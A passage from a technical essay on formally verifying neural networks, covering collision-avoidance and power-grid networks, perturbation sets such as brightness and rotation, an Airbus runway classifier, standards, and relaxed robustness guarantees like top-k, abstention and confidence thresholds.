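The fast encounter in the third row is less clear. Bak and Tran think the aircraft could have escaped if the system had stopped advising a right turn near the end. Their trace shows that the advisory changed only twice, from no action to a weak right turn and later to a strong one. Each change came in the same second as a switch between two of the 45 networks, when the time to loss of vertical separation fell from 71 to 70 seconds and then from 8 to 7. Nothing abrupt happens to the aircraft at those moments. The coincidence shows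 that dividing a task among networks can itself create jumps, though it doesn't prove that the switches caused the near collision.

In the last encounter, Bak and Tran consider a jump the likely cause, but the jump is in how the system represents an angle. Bearings run from −180 to 180 degrees, so when an intruder almost directly behind moves by only 2 degrees, its bearing can change from −179 to 179 within a second. A ball around one of these inputs doesn't contain the other, so local robustness doesn't limit how much the advisory changes between them. The same wraparound occurred in the other three encounters without changing the advisory. Giving the intruder's position in x and y coordinates, as a simpler relative of the system does, removes the wraparound.

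Bak and Tran also proved that, under their assumptions, the rounded system has no near collisions when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and does not extend to the system without rounding. Random testing would have been a poor substitute for this search. Among 1.5 million random encounters, they found an average of 17 near collisions when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and 0.07 when their vertical separation was changing.

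### Stability of power grids

A grid operator has to know whether the present mix of generation and demand is safe. One test is small-signal stability, which asks whether the oscillations after a small disturbance die out. Engineers approximate the grid's equations near the operating point by linear ones and compute their eigenvalues. For an eigenvalue σ ± jω, the damping ratio is

ζ = −σ / √(σ² + ω²).

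An oscillation dies out if its damping ratio ζ is positive and grows if ζ is negative, so the grid's behaviour changes at 0%. Operators usually require a higher minimum, for example 3%, to keep the grid away from that dangerous threshold. The jump at 3% exists only in the operators' rule.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, state the proximity assumption that points around a safe operating point are likely to be safe too. Whenever their verifier finds an input where the label changes, they run the conventional physical calculation instead of relying on this assumption. The calculation shows whether the input really crossed the safety boundary or the network made a mistake.

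On a small test grid with nine nodes, adding 1,152 mistakes found near the training examples to the training data and retraining the network raised accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%. At the largest perturbation, 10% of each input's range, the share of test points with a confirmed false change fell from 2.9% to 0.9%. But for perturbations above 1%, the share of points where the label never changed stayed about the same, because many of the changes were genuine crossings. An ordinary robustness score, which lacks this check, would therefore have missed most of the improvement. The check examines only the changed input that the verifier returns, so the number of confirmed mistakes is a lower bound.

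Another of their networks, for a grid with 14 nodes, shows that high scores can be uninformative when one class is rare. It tests for small-signal stability as well as for the failure of single lines. For more than 99% of test points, no change of up to 1% altered the network's classification. However, only 15 of the 1,500 test points were safe, so a network that always output "unsafe" would be 99% accurate and perfectly robust. The trained network correctly classified 12 of the 15. At one safe point, lowering four generators' outputs by 0.5% of their range produced a false "unsafe" classification.

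In *Closing the Loop*, Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022) predict the damping ratio itself for a planned wind-power hub in the North Sea. They predict the lowest ratio across all cases in which one turbine fails. If the ratio in each case varies continuously, the lowest ratio does too, though it can have a kink where the worst case changes from one turbine's failure to another's.

In this study, damping ratios from 2.75% to 3.25% count as marginal. Starting from each corner of the input range, a verifier finds the largest box in which the predicted ratio stays on the same side of the 3% threshold, and stops when the prediction comes within a chosen margin of it. The narrower of the study's two margins is 0.25 percentage points. A corner that is itself too close to the threshold gets no certificate.

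Stopping early can make a certificate safe to rely on only if the network's error is smaller than the margin. If the predicted ratio is at least 3.25% throughout a box, and no prediction in the box is off by more than 0.25 points, the true ratio is at least 3% everywhere in it. The certificate establishes only the first of these conditions. Stiasny and colleagues use their certificates for a less demanding purpose, to avoid collecting more training data in regions that are already clear. The boxes ruled out only about 40% to 50% of the input range, even though fewer than 1% of test points were marginal.

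### Whether robust and accurate classifiers can be continuous

Continuous scores fit jumps badly, so continuity might stop networks from being both accurate and robust. In *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers*, Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2023) argue that it does in some tasks. Their theorem applies to certain domains with complex-valued coordinates. If simple equations describe the boundary between classes piece by piece, a continuous classifier exists only when one such equation describes the whole boundary. In a domain with holes, the equations for the pieces may not combine into one. They add that the theorem does not establish what happens in general.

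For ordinary real-valued inputs, a continuous score always exists, namely the distance from the class boundary, taken as positive in one class and negative in the other. Like Yang and colleagues' construction, it is accurate and robust away from the boundary, but nobody knows the boundary well enough to compute the score.

Their experiments measure "continuity bias", the smallest worst-case loss that any continuous function can achieve on a target that jumps. A continuous function can still give the right labels when this bias is positive. If the target is −1 on one side of a boundary and +1 on the other, a continuous score has to pass through 0, where it is off by 1, but its sign can be right on both sides.

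The experimental evidence is suggestive at best. Barati and colleagues trained one classifier on ordinary images and another on attacked images that a detector had picked out. On MNIST, the first classified 89.0% of ordinary images correctly, and the second 90.0% of attacked images. A single classifier trained on both kinds scored 88.6% on ordinary images and 88.0% on attacked ones. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the separate classifiers scored 75.5% and 75.2%, and the single classifier scored 72.8% and 74.1%.

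In a separate test with ordinary networks, switching between two specialists again beat a single network by a statistically significant margin. But two specialists have twice as many weights, and training lasted only five passes through the data. As a control, the researchers repeated the test with continuous targets, where they expected no difference. On MNIST, the control statistic was 2.10, which is significant at the 5% level (cut-off 1.73) but not at the 1% level (cut-off 2.54). On CIFAR-10, their method failed to train an accurate classifier. They acknowledge that the question remains open.

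Barati and colleagues suggest using different classifiers in different regions. This suggestion doesn't depend on the theorem, and it may help whenever it is hard to make one network steep in one place and flat in another. They warn that an attacker who knows the two classifiers and the rule for switching between them could evade both.

### Using known jumps in verification

When the location of a jump is known, an engineer can split the domain there and verify the network on each part against the correct answer for that part. In the strip example, the network would have to output A up to 0.44, B from there to 0.46, and A again above that. The network that always outputs A would fail on the middle part. For the bouncing ball, the split lies at the height from which the ball just reaches the floor, and a separate smooth formula applies on each side. The penalty in the collision-avoidance table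 was handled similarly, with a formula for the jump and a network that learns only the rest.

Splitting the domain between networks helps less when the splits don't fall where the domain jumps. The 45 collision-avoidance networks divide the time to loss of vertical separation at points chosen for the lookup table's grid. A certificate for one network doesn't cover the switch to the next, so the behaviour across each dividing line needs a separate check.

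The property for each part can be a range of safe actions instead of a single answer. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues do this for a simplified game in which one aircraft tries to intercept another, and both can only climb or descend. They first work out mathematically when the defending aircraft can still escape by passing above or below, and which accelerations that takes. Of 23.2 million small cells, about 185,000 are critical, meaning that the aircraft can escape only if it acts correctly now. A verifier then checks whether the network's choice is safe throughout each critical cell.

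The network passed in only 21,400 of them, and more than 90% of the others contained a counterexample. Random simulations made the failures look less severe, because only 9.9% of the simulations entered a critical cell. The counterexamples are more informative than a change of label, since each is a state where the network fails to choose an action proven safe.

If a complete reference exists, a verifier can compare the network with it directly. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* sets out to verify that the 45 networks reproduce the lookup tables. Such a comparison would expose a network that had swapped left and right, which a stability map cannot do. The verifier must still decide how to interpolate between the table's grid points, and MathWorks warns that the wrong scheme can lead to collisions.

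A physical model can serve as the reference over a continuous region. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis use one this way for a grid with 162 nodes and 17 adjustable power sources. Their verifier proved that the neural network answers "unsafe" for every input in which generation can match demand and every source is below 65.2% of its range. A separate optimisation on the physical model proved that no operating point is safe unless at least one source reaches 66.2%. The neural network is therefore right throughout the region below 65.2%. The proof needs no proximity assumption, but it relies on the physical model, which uses a simplified linear description of how power flows through the grid.

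## Input regions defined by realistic changes

Engineers rarely have a physical model or lookup table that gives the right answer for a camera image. Instead of certifying a ball around the image, they can certify a perturbation set made of changes they believe preserve the class, such as dimmer light or a slight rotation. Their assumption then concerns particular kinds of change rather than proximity in general, which makes it easier to test.

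### Objections to the ball

According to the survey that described verifiers as reliant on proximity and smoothness, robustness in a region around a point is also little guide to which real-world changes a system tolerates, or how likely those changes are. For an autonomous car, robustness to changes in image contrast matters less than robustness to changes in the weather. Counterexamples from such a region are also hard to act on. Engineers who learn that a network misses white cars driving away on forest roads know which pictures to collect, but they can't work that out from a speckled picture of a car.

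In the University of York's guidance on road vehicles, Khlaaf and Ryan of the safety consultancy Adelard call local robustness "pointwise robustness". They write that meaningful regions are hard to define, that the regions in use are arbitrary and conservative, and that nobody can list all the future inputs around which the model's output should stay constant. They find it unclear what assurance, if any, the analysis would provide. *TIGARS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), the project report behind the guidance, adds that an attacker has little reason to make invisible changes when covering a stop sign works as well.

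Their conclusion is too strong when an instrument's known error determines the input region, as with the thermometer. It is fair for most balls around images, because the usual radii are chosen by convention. The point about future inputs applies to any certificate for a region around a test image, including a region defined by realistic changes.

### Turning a change into a few numbers

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, write a change as a function f(x, δ), where x is the image, δ is the amount of change and f(x, 0) = x. The perturbation set, which they call a feature neighbourhood, is

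{f(x, δ) : 0 ≤ δ ≤ δ̄},

where δ̄ is the largest amount allowed. Several changes can follow one another, each with its own limit. However many pixels an image has, if only its hue and brightness can vary, the set has just two dimensions.

A brightness change adds the same number b to every pixel. The engineer puts a layer in front of the network that takes b as its input and computes each pixel as xᵢ + b, with xᵢ fixed at its original value. The verifier then has an ordinary problem with a single input, b, which ranges from −β to β. Contrast works the same way, with each pixel computed as μ + c(xᵢ − μ), where μ is a fixed average brightness and c = 1 leaves the image unchanged.

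An image with two pixels, 0.3 and 0.5, shows why the extra layer matters. Suppose the network's margin is the second pixel minus the first, which is 0.2. A brightness change adds the same amount to both pixels, so the margin stays at 0.2 and the verifier can certify the whole set. The smallest L∞ ball that contains every image produced by a brightness change of up to 0.2 also contains the image (0.5, 0.3), where the margin is −0.2. A verifier given that ball would report a failure that no brightness change can cause.

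Hue is an angle on a colour wheel. Pure red, (1, 0, 0), is at 0 degrees and yellow, (1, 1, 0), is at 60 degrees. Between them, the green value rises linearly from 0 to 1. If saturation and lightness stay fixed, the red, green and blue values are each piecewise linear functions of the angle, so a few ReLUs can compute them.

Rotation is harder. For each pixel at position (u, v) from the centre of the new image, a program looks up the point

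(u cos θ + v sin θ, −u sin θ + v cos θ)

in the original. This point usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the nearest four. The result is not linear in the angle θ. The verifier therefore needs lower and upper bounds on each pixel over a range of angles, and it can tighten them by splitting the range. A rotation of 5 degrees moves a pixel that is 14 pixels from the centre by about 1.2 pixels, which can turn it from black to white. An L∞ ball that included such a rotation might need a radius of 1, the largest possible.

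Splitting the parameter range is practical because there are few parameters. Some verifiers cut the range into equal parts, and others divide any part on which the proof fails. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's program, VeeP, uses earlier steps to predict how long the next proof will take and whether it will succeed, and chooses the size of each part accordingly. They tested it on changes in brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness, using networks for four image datasets, including ImageNet. With a limit of 90 minutes, VeeP certified on average at least 96% of the largest certifiable range, in 29 minutes. Dividing only the failed parts reached 74% in 54 minutes, and using equal parts reached 73% in 62 minutes.

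### Whether the class survives the change

Instead of proximity, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen explicitly assume that neither people nor networks should misclassify an image because of these changes. The changes can therefore be plainly visible. Whether the assumption holds depends on the task and the size of the change. A hue shift of 120 degrees turns red into green, which doesn't matter for recognising a car but reverses the meaning of a traffic light. A rotation of 180 degrees turns a 6 into a 9. At c = 0, the contrast formula turns every image into the same uniform grey.

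People can test this assumption far more thoroughly than they can test proximity in a ball. Varying the brightness in 20 equal steps gives 21 images, whereas even a small ball contains far too many to check. Three parameters with 21 values each give 9,261 images, which is a lot of work for each photograph but possible for a few photographs. If viewers see the same class in every image, the engineer still has to assume that the class doesn't change and change back between neighbouring steps, but this is a much weaker assumption than proximity throughout a ball.

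The set must also include the changes the system will encounter. Adding the same number to every pixel doesn't produce a shadow across half the image, and rotating a flat photograph doesn't show what a camera sees as it moves around a car. Engineers could test coverage by photographing one scene in different conditions and measuring how far each photo is from the closest image in the set. Some difference will always remain, if only from sensor noise. A realistic set therefore needs a small ball around each transformed image, and the proximity assumption has to hold within that ball.

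### The Airbus runway classifier

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to a prototype neural network from Airbus, which had recorded video on 400 flights. The network classifies objects seen from an aircraft on the ground as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. It takes greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, has about 8,000 ReLUs and correctly classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%). Airbus does not intend to use this version in service.

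The researchers ran the verifier Marabou on the correctly classified images, with three kinds of change. Noise could alter each pixel independently by up to ε, which is the usual L∞ ball. Brightness could shift all pixels together by up to β, and the contrast factor c could range from 1 − γ to 1 + γ. A proof for one range also covers every smaller range, and a counterexample also refutes every larger one, so they could deduce about 60% of the results without running the verifier. The counts for brightness and noise cover the 1,097 images whose analysis finished within 80 hours. Some single noise problems still reached their own time limit:

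| Change | Largest amount | Proved robust | Counterexample | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (β) | 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness (β) | 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast (γ) | 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast (γ) | 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast (γ) | 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 |
| Noise (ε) | 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise (ε) | 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Noise (ε) | 0.2 | 2 | 1,087 | 8 |

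Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is about equally robust to brightness and contrast and much more sensitive to noise. They find this somewhat reassuring, because engineers can reduce camera noise but can't control the weather or the time of day.

Part of the difference follows from the definitions. A brightness change of at most 0.1 moves every pixel by at most 0.1, so the noise ball of radius 0.1 contains every image in the brightness set, and no network can be more robust to noise than to brightness at the same amount. The definitions don't determine the size of the gap, however. Even if every image without a verdict were robust, only 268 would withstand noise of 0.1, compared with 1,073 for brightness. The verifier searches for the worst possible pattern of noise over 1,024 pixels, which a camera sensor is very unlikely to produce, so these counterexamples don't show that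 the network fails under ordinary sensor noise.

The results were worse when brightness and noise varied together than when each varied alone. When brightness could vary by up to 0.4 in addition to noise of 0.05, the number of proofs fell from 235 to 69 and the number of counterexamples rose from 325 to 533. Real photographs always contain some noise, so the results for brightness alone probably overstate the network's robustness.

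The brightness formula also differs from a camera because it lets pixel values rise above the maximum. In an overexposed photograph, the bright areas all reach the same white and lose their detail, and the proofs don't cover that loss. Elboher and colleagues show some altered images but report no test of whether people still recognise the objects after the largest changes. If the correct class stays the same, the study supports the claim that the network classifies 1,073 of the 1,342 test images (80%) correctly under any uniform brightness shift of up to 0.1.

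### Regions drawn by a generative model

Formulas cover only the changes that someone can write down. A generative model could supply others, such as differences in handwriting. The model is a network G trained on real images to produce similar ones. It turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z).

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, train a separate generator G_c for each class c and connect its output to the classifier C. The combined network takes z as input and returns a class, so a ball around z becomes a region of generated images. They call the classifier (ε, δ)-robust if, for every class c,

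Pr[C(G_c(z′)) = c for every z′ with ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

where z comes from a normal distribution. A simpler property, global correctness, drops the ball and requires only that C(G_c(z)) = c with probability at least 1 − δ. Both definitions partly answer Khlaaf and Ryan's point about future inputs, because they cover everything the generator can produce, weighted by how often it does so.

To estimate the probability in the robustness definition, one draws many values of z and runs a verifier on the ball around each. Fijalkow and Gupta estimate that 10,000 samples give a precision of about one percentage point. At one minute per proof, this would take a week for each MNIST digit. They judged this infeasible with 2019 verifiers, at least for comparing several classifiers, so they measured global correctness and searched for counterexamples. Their attacks took less than a minute to find pairs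 of nearby generator inputs whose images the classifier labelled differently.

Some of their classifiers and generators learned from the standard MNIST digits, and others from an augmented set that also included rotated, sheared and shifted digits. These are the percentages of images that received the intended label:

| Classifier | MNIST test set | Standard generator | Augmented generator |
|---|---|---|---|
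| Large, standard training | 99.80 | 99.38 | 93.80 |
| Large, augmented training | 99.84 | 99.25 | 97.66 |
| Madry and colleagues' robust training | 99.6 | 98.87 | 93.17 |

These classifiers score almost the same on the test set but differ more on images from the augmented generator. Fijalkow and Gupta write that robustly trained networks do well on these images. The table gives little support for this, since its robustly trained network scored slightly below the large network with standard training. Another robustly trained network reached 94.78%, only about one point above that large network.

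This approach replaces the proximity assumption with two others. Each generator must be faithful, producing only members of its class, and complete, producing every kind of image that will occur. To test faithfulness, the researchers showed 100 generated digits to five people, who correctly identified 96. If the other four are typical, a classifier that always agreed with people would score about 96%, less than any of the three classifiers scored with the standard generator. The sample is too small to say much about the difference, but it shows that a classifier can score near 100% by agreeing with the generator's mistakes. An unfaithful generator also causes false alarms. If the generator for 8s draws something that people read as a 3, a classifier that answers "3" is marked wrong.

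Completeness is harder to establish. Fijalkow and Gupta trained two generators on separate halves of a larger digit collection and got similar scores from both, which suggests that the choice of sample matters little. The kind of image that the generator imitates matters much more, because switching to the augmented generator lowered the score of the large network with standard training by 5.6 points. A direct test would take real images that the generator had never seen and search for a z that reproduces each one, since the guarantee doesn't cover images that the generator can't reproduce.

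Using one generator per class also avoids the chain argument, because every output of G₈ counts as an 8 by definition. With a single generator for all digits, the proximity assumption would fail somewhere between a z that produces a 3 and one that produces an 8.

A generator does not need fixed classes if its inputs include a physical quantity that determines the correct output. For a camera on a taxiing aircraft, one input could be the distance from the centreline. A formula could then give the correct steering for each distance, and a verifier could compare the network's output with it. Such a proof would not need the proximity assumption, but it would apply to the real camera only to the extent that the generated images match what the camera sees at each distance.

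### What standards require of a region

Under the international standard on formal methods for neural networks, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), developers should describe the domain by clearly defined attributes and bound those attributes in the robustness specification. The standard gives the example of a car that should keep its label under any rotation of up to 5 degrees.

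The standard calls an unchanging output "stability". It recommends testing stability where the expected behaviour is regular, and advises against it for chaotic systems except to compare networks. According to the standard, the test relies on prior information about the expected output, which can come from the developer, a simulation or a solver. The test suits domains "where the expected answer is known to be similar", so the missing premise of the safety argument becomes a condition for using the test.

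The wording on realistic changes is less clear. ISO/IEC's 2022 draft said that environmental variations, such as weather and lighting, are typically not expected to change the network's output. The published version replaces "output" with "robustness", so it no longer specifies whether the correct output should stay the same.

Aviation rules for AI are not yet final. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It opened them for three months of consultation in November 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). In August 2025, the drafters of the industry standard for developing AI systems, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, aimed to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE International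 and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, explain that the draft standard and EASA's existing guidance cover only systems whose failure would have "Major" or "Minor" effects, the less critical categories. Neither document prescribes particular tools or methods. At the end of the design phase, developers check properties such as stability and robustness and identify the conditions under which these properties hold, such as the range of inputs. In practice, developers are therefore left to do much of the work of choosing and justifying a region.

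Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) give such a defence in a second Airbus study, *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*. They report that EASA lists local stability among the robustness properties to assess. Their networks replace a slow simulation, predicting 81 stresses in an aircraft's structure from 216 loads. They let each load vary by 5% and require each predicted stress to stay within 5% of its original value, or within 1 unit if that value is 10 or less. They took these limits from structural experts' safety requirements, and they justify requiring stability on the physical grounds that similar loads should cause similar stresses.

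This is a better justification than convention, but it doesn't guarantee that the limits are right. Suppose a stress equals one load minus another, and the loads are 100 and 80. The stress is 20, so a 5% limit allows it to change by at most 1. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the stress becomes 105 − 76 = 29. A network that predicted this perfectly would fail the test. Similar loads do cause similar stresses here, but the stresses can differ by more than 5%.

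A network trained for only two epochs passed the test at 558 of 1,000 points, and one trained for 500 epochs passed at 552. The test compares a network's predictions only with one another, so these results can't show whether a given failure is an error or correct physics. Running the original simulation at the failing inputs would determine this.

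## Guarantees that allow the answer to change near class boundaries

Realistic perturbation sets change which inputs a guarantee covers. Another approach keeps the ball but relaxes what the network must do inside it, so a legitimate change of answer no longer counts as a fault.

Suppose a network scores a photograph 3 for "leopard", 1 for "jaguar" and −1 for "truck". A slightly altered copy scores 1.8, 2 and −1, so the answer changes to "jaguar". Local robustness forbids this change just as it forbids a change to "truck".

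### Several acceptable labels

Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, argue that some adversarial examples matter less than others. The mistake may be understandable, such as confusing a leopard with a jaguar, or the image may show objects from two classes, which makes the choice of label arbitrary.

Image benchmarks often accept an answer if the correct label is among the k highest scores. The corresponding guarantee, top-k robustness, requires the set of the k highest-scoring classes to stay the same throughout the ball. The leopard network passes for k = 2, because the top two classes are leopard and jaguar in both pictures. But top-k robustness is not weaker than local robustness. If the altered copy scored 1.6 for "leopard", 1.4 for "jaguar" and 1.5 for "truck", the answer would still be "leopard", but the network would fail for k = 2 because "truck" would replace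 "jaguar" in second place.

Leino and Fredrikson define relaxed top-K robustness, which requires the set of the k highest-scoring labels to stay the same for at least one k up to K. Affinity robustness also requires that set to lie within a group of labels approved in advance. Their formula allows a different k for each altered input, but their certifier uses one k for the whole ball, and only that version guarantees a fixed set of labels.

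The certifier applies the Lipschitz test from the first section to each class in the top k against each class outside it. Leino and Fredrikson trained networks for each guarantee at an L2 radius of 0.141. EuroSAT consists of satellite images in ten classes of land use, and CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses:

| Images | Guarantee | Correct and certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|---|
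| EuroSAT | One label | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | Up to three labels | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| EuroSAT | Approved groups (highway, river, crops) | 81.9% | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | One label | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Up to five labels | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Labels from one superclass | 32.3% | 59.9% |

Part of the gain comes from a looser criterion, since a set counts as correct if it contains the right label. This seems fair for EuroSAT, where each image has one label but a picture labelled "highway" may show a road through a field. The one-label network failed to certify 39% of the highway images. The three-label network certified 72% of these uncertified images, often grouping "highway" with a crop or with housing.

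A certified set also needs only a weaker proximity assumption. If the top two labels are leopard and jaguar throughout the ball, the true class may change between them, but not to any other class. A system that reports both labels is then right everywhere in the ball, but one that reports only the top label still needs the original assumption.

### Classifiers that abstain

According to *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024), a network with several classes can be robust everywhere at a fixed radius only if its classes are separated by a strip where either class is allowed. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a strip. Leino and colleagues create one by adding an "abstain" output to the network.

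If the network's top class is j, its scores are yᵢ, and Kᵢ is a Lipschitz constant for score i, the extra output has the score

y_abstain = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε over all i ≠ j.

The method takes each rival class's score and adds the most that score could gain on class j's within the ball. If any of these sums exceeds yⱼ, the modified network abstains. Leino and colleagues prove that whenever it doesn't abstain, the original network is locally robust at that input for radius ε. By their earlier result, any two inputs that the modified network assigns to different classes are more than 2ε apart.

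A tighter version uses the Lipschitz constant of the margin, which was √10 for the one-input network in the first section. At a radius of 0.1, that network abstains when its margin is within 0.316 of zero, which happens from x = 0.561 to 0.772. If the true class changes at 0.75, the original network is wrong from 2/3 to 0.75, and abstaining removes all these errors. But if the true class changes at 0.85, the network still wrongly answers A from 0.772 to 0.85. The abstention region surrounds the network's own boundary, so abstaining removes all the errors only if the true boundary is close by.

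Meeting this guarantee can reduce accuracy substantially. On CIFAR-10, at an L2 radius of 36/255, an ordinary network classified 85.7% of test images correctly. The network trained to abstain would have been right on 77.0% if it had always answered, but it gave certified correct answers for only 58.4%. Training therefore lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, and abstaining withheld another 18.6 points of correct answers. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the corresponding figures were 99.2%, 99.0% and 95.7%. A network that always abstains satisfies the guarantee, so the guarantee means little unless the abstention rate is also reported.

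### Similar scores instead of identical answers

Katz and colleagues proposed comparing scores instead of labels. Their global property requires that if two inputs in a region are within distance ε of each other, their scores for every class differ by less than a tolerance τ. They prefer this near a class boundary, where the label has to change but the scores can change gradually.

In the one-input network, h1 and h2 can serve as the scores of the two classes. Per unit of input, h1 changes by at most 2 and h2 by at most 1, so at a radius of 0.1 a tolerance of 0.21 holds everywhere. It holds even at x = 2/3, where no local robustness certificate is possible, but also from 2/3 to 0.75, where the network is wrong.

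A verifier checking the global property has to analyse two copies of the network at once, with neither input fixed. In 2017, Reluplex could do this for networks with a few dozen nodes, while it could check local robustness for networks with several hundred. Katz and colleagues therefore suggested fixing one of the two inputs, which gives the local version they tested on the collision-avoidance network. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the harder problem with two free inputs.

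### Properties stated in terms of confidence

Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, convert scores to percentages with the softmax function:

Conf(t) = 100 · e^(yₜ) / (e^(y₁) + … + e^(yₘ)),

where m is the number of classes. The original photograph is then a leopard with 86.7% confidence, and the altered copy is a jaguar with 53.5%. They define a small language for combining limits on confidence with linear inequalities between scores, and use it to express three properties:

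- Relaxed robustness allows the answer to change if the confidence in the new answer is below a threshold.
- Strong robustness applies when the original answer's confidence is high enough. The answer must then stay the same, with its confidence above a second threshold.
- Smoothness limits how many percentage points the confidence in the original answer can rise or fall.

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, had already studied a form of strong robustness that uses raw scores.

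Verifiers work with linear inequalities, but softmax contains exponentials. Afzal and colleagues therefore bound it using d, the lead of class t over its nearest rival:

100 / (1 + (m − 1)e^(−d)) ≤ Conf(t) ≤ 100 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The lower bound is exact when all the rivals tie, and the upper bound is approached when only one rival matters. A lead below ln 4, or about 1.39, therefore guarantees a confidence below 80%. If c is the original answer, relaxed robustness at 80% holds if, at every input in the ball, at least one of these conditions is true:

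- y_c > yᵢ for every other class i;
- for every class i, some other class j satisfies yᵢ < yⱼ + 1.39.

The jaguar leads by only 0.2, so the second condition accepts it. Strong robustness uses the lower bound. With three classes, a lead above 0.29 guarantees more than 40% confidence, so the verifier checks that y_c > yᵢ + 0.29 for every other class. Smoothness needs one condition for each end of the permitted range.

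These bounds can cause false alarms but never false proofs. With ten classes, a lead of 1.39 guarantees a confidence of only 30.8%. A verifier could therefore report a counterexample to relaxed robustness at an 80% confidence threshold even though the network's confidence in the wrong answer was about 31%.

Most verifiers handle properties that mix "and" and "or" badly, so Afzal and colleagues append the property to the network as extra layers. For example, a sum of ReLUs is zero exactly when every expression inside them is zero or negative, which encodes "and". The verifier then has to check only one output. This let them use α,β-CROWN, which solved more problems than Marabou did with the properties written directly as constraints.

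### What happened in the tests

The experiments consisted of 8,870 tasks, which apparently came from checking 458 problems from past verification competitions under many properties and thresholds. On 90 MNIST problems, the share with a proof was 70.0% for local robustness and higher for relaxed top-2 robustness (82.2%) and affinity robustness (78.9%). On 305 CIFAR-10 problems, the share was 72.1% for local robustness and lower for relaxed top-2 robustness (51.5%) and affinity robustness (53.1%).

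That fall happened because the verifier ran out of time more often, on 39.3% and 37.4% of the CIFAR-10 problems for the two weaker properties, compared with 13.4% for ordinary local robustness. The networks can't have caused it, because any network that is locally robust at an input also has both weaker properties there. Checking local robustness first would therefore recover the missing proofs.

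Raising the confidence threshold for relaxed robustness produced more proofs on both datasets, but it made no difference for three networks that classify German traffic signs. At every threshold, including 98%, 42 of the 45 problems had counterexamples and three timed out. One network changed its answer for an 80 km/h sign to 120 km/h after a change of at most 5/255 per pixel. Its confidence in the wrong answer was 99.99%, so the mistake still counts when uncertain mistakes are ignored.

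The MNIST networks show that a threshold can be too high. Their confidence was below 57% on every original image in the test, so a threshold of 80% allows wrong answers given with more confidence than the network had on any original.

### Confidence-based global robustness

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to all inputs at once. If the network's confidence at x is above κ, every input within the chosen distance of x must get the same answer as x. A network with class boundaries cannot be robust everywhere, but it can meet this condition if it is uncertain near those boundaries.

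They proved that a network for judging credit risk has this property above a confidence of 75%, and found counterexamples below 70%. They also report that two other networks, which predict income and bar exam results, are robust at every confidence above 50%. This second result is less impressive than it sounds, because a network that ignored its inputs would also achieve it. A two-class network's confidence in its answer is always at least 50%, so the threshold excludes only exact ties. By the chain argument, a two-class network that is robust above 50% must give the same answer for all values of its continuous inputs once its categorical inputs are fixed, unless wide bands of ties separate its classes.

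The softmax bounds limit this method to networks with few classes. With three classes, the error can reach 17.1 percentage points, so certifying a threshold of 90% means proving the property at 72.9%. The same formula gives an error of 50 points for ten classes.

In their 2026 work on global robustness, Athavale and colleagues found the original rule too strict, because it forbids a confident answer from changing even to a very uncertain one. Their symmetric version requires two nearby answers to agree only if both are confident. With a threshold of 80%, the leopard and jaguar pictures violate the original rule but not the symmetric one. The new verifier handles networks with up to 500 ReLUs, up from 15.

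*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) calculates the confidence threshold instead of asking the user for one. It measures confidence as the gap between the highest class score and the next highest, and searches for the smallest gap at which no permitted change to the input alters the classification. For one MNIST network, the method found the exact gap needed to prevent a 2 from being classified as a 3 when a 3-by-3-pixel square at the centre turns black. A targeted version can allow a dog to be reclassified as a cat but not as a truck.

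### One set of scores, different verdicts

The table applies these rules to the original photograph, which has scores of 3, 1 and −1, and to three possible altered copies. The first two copies have the scores already given (1.8, 2 and −1; 1.6, 1.4 and 1.5). The third has the same scores as the original, but a person sees a jaguar in it.

| Requirement | Answer becomes jaguar, 53.5% | Answer stays leopard, 36.7% | Answer stays leopard, 86.7%, but the animal is a jaguar |
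|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Top-2 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Relaxed top-2 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Affinity, with leopard and jaguar grouped | Passes | Passes | Passes |
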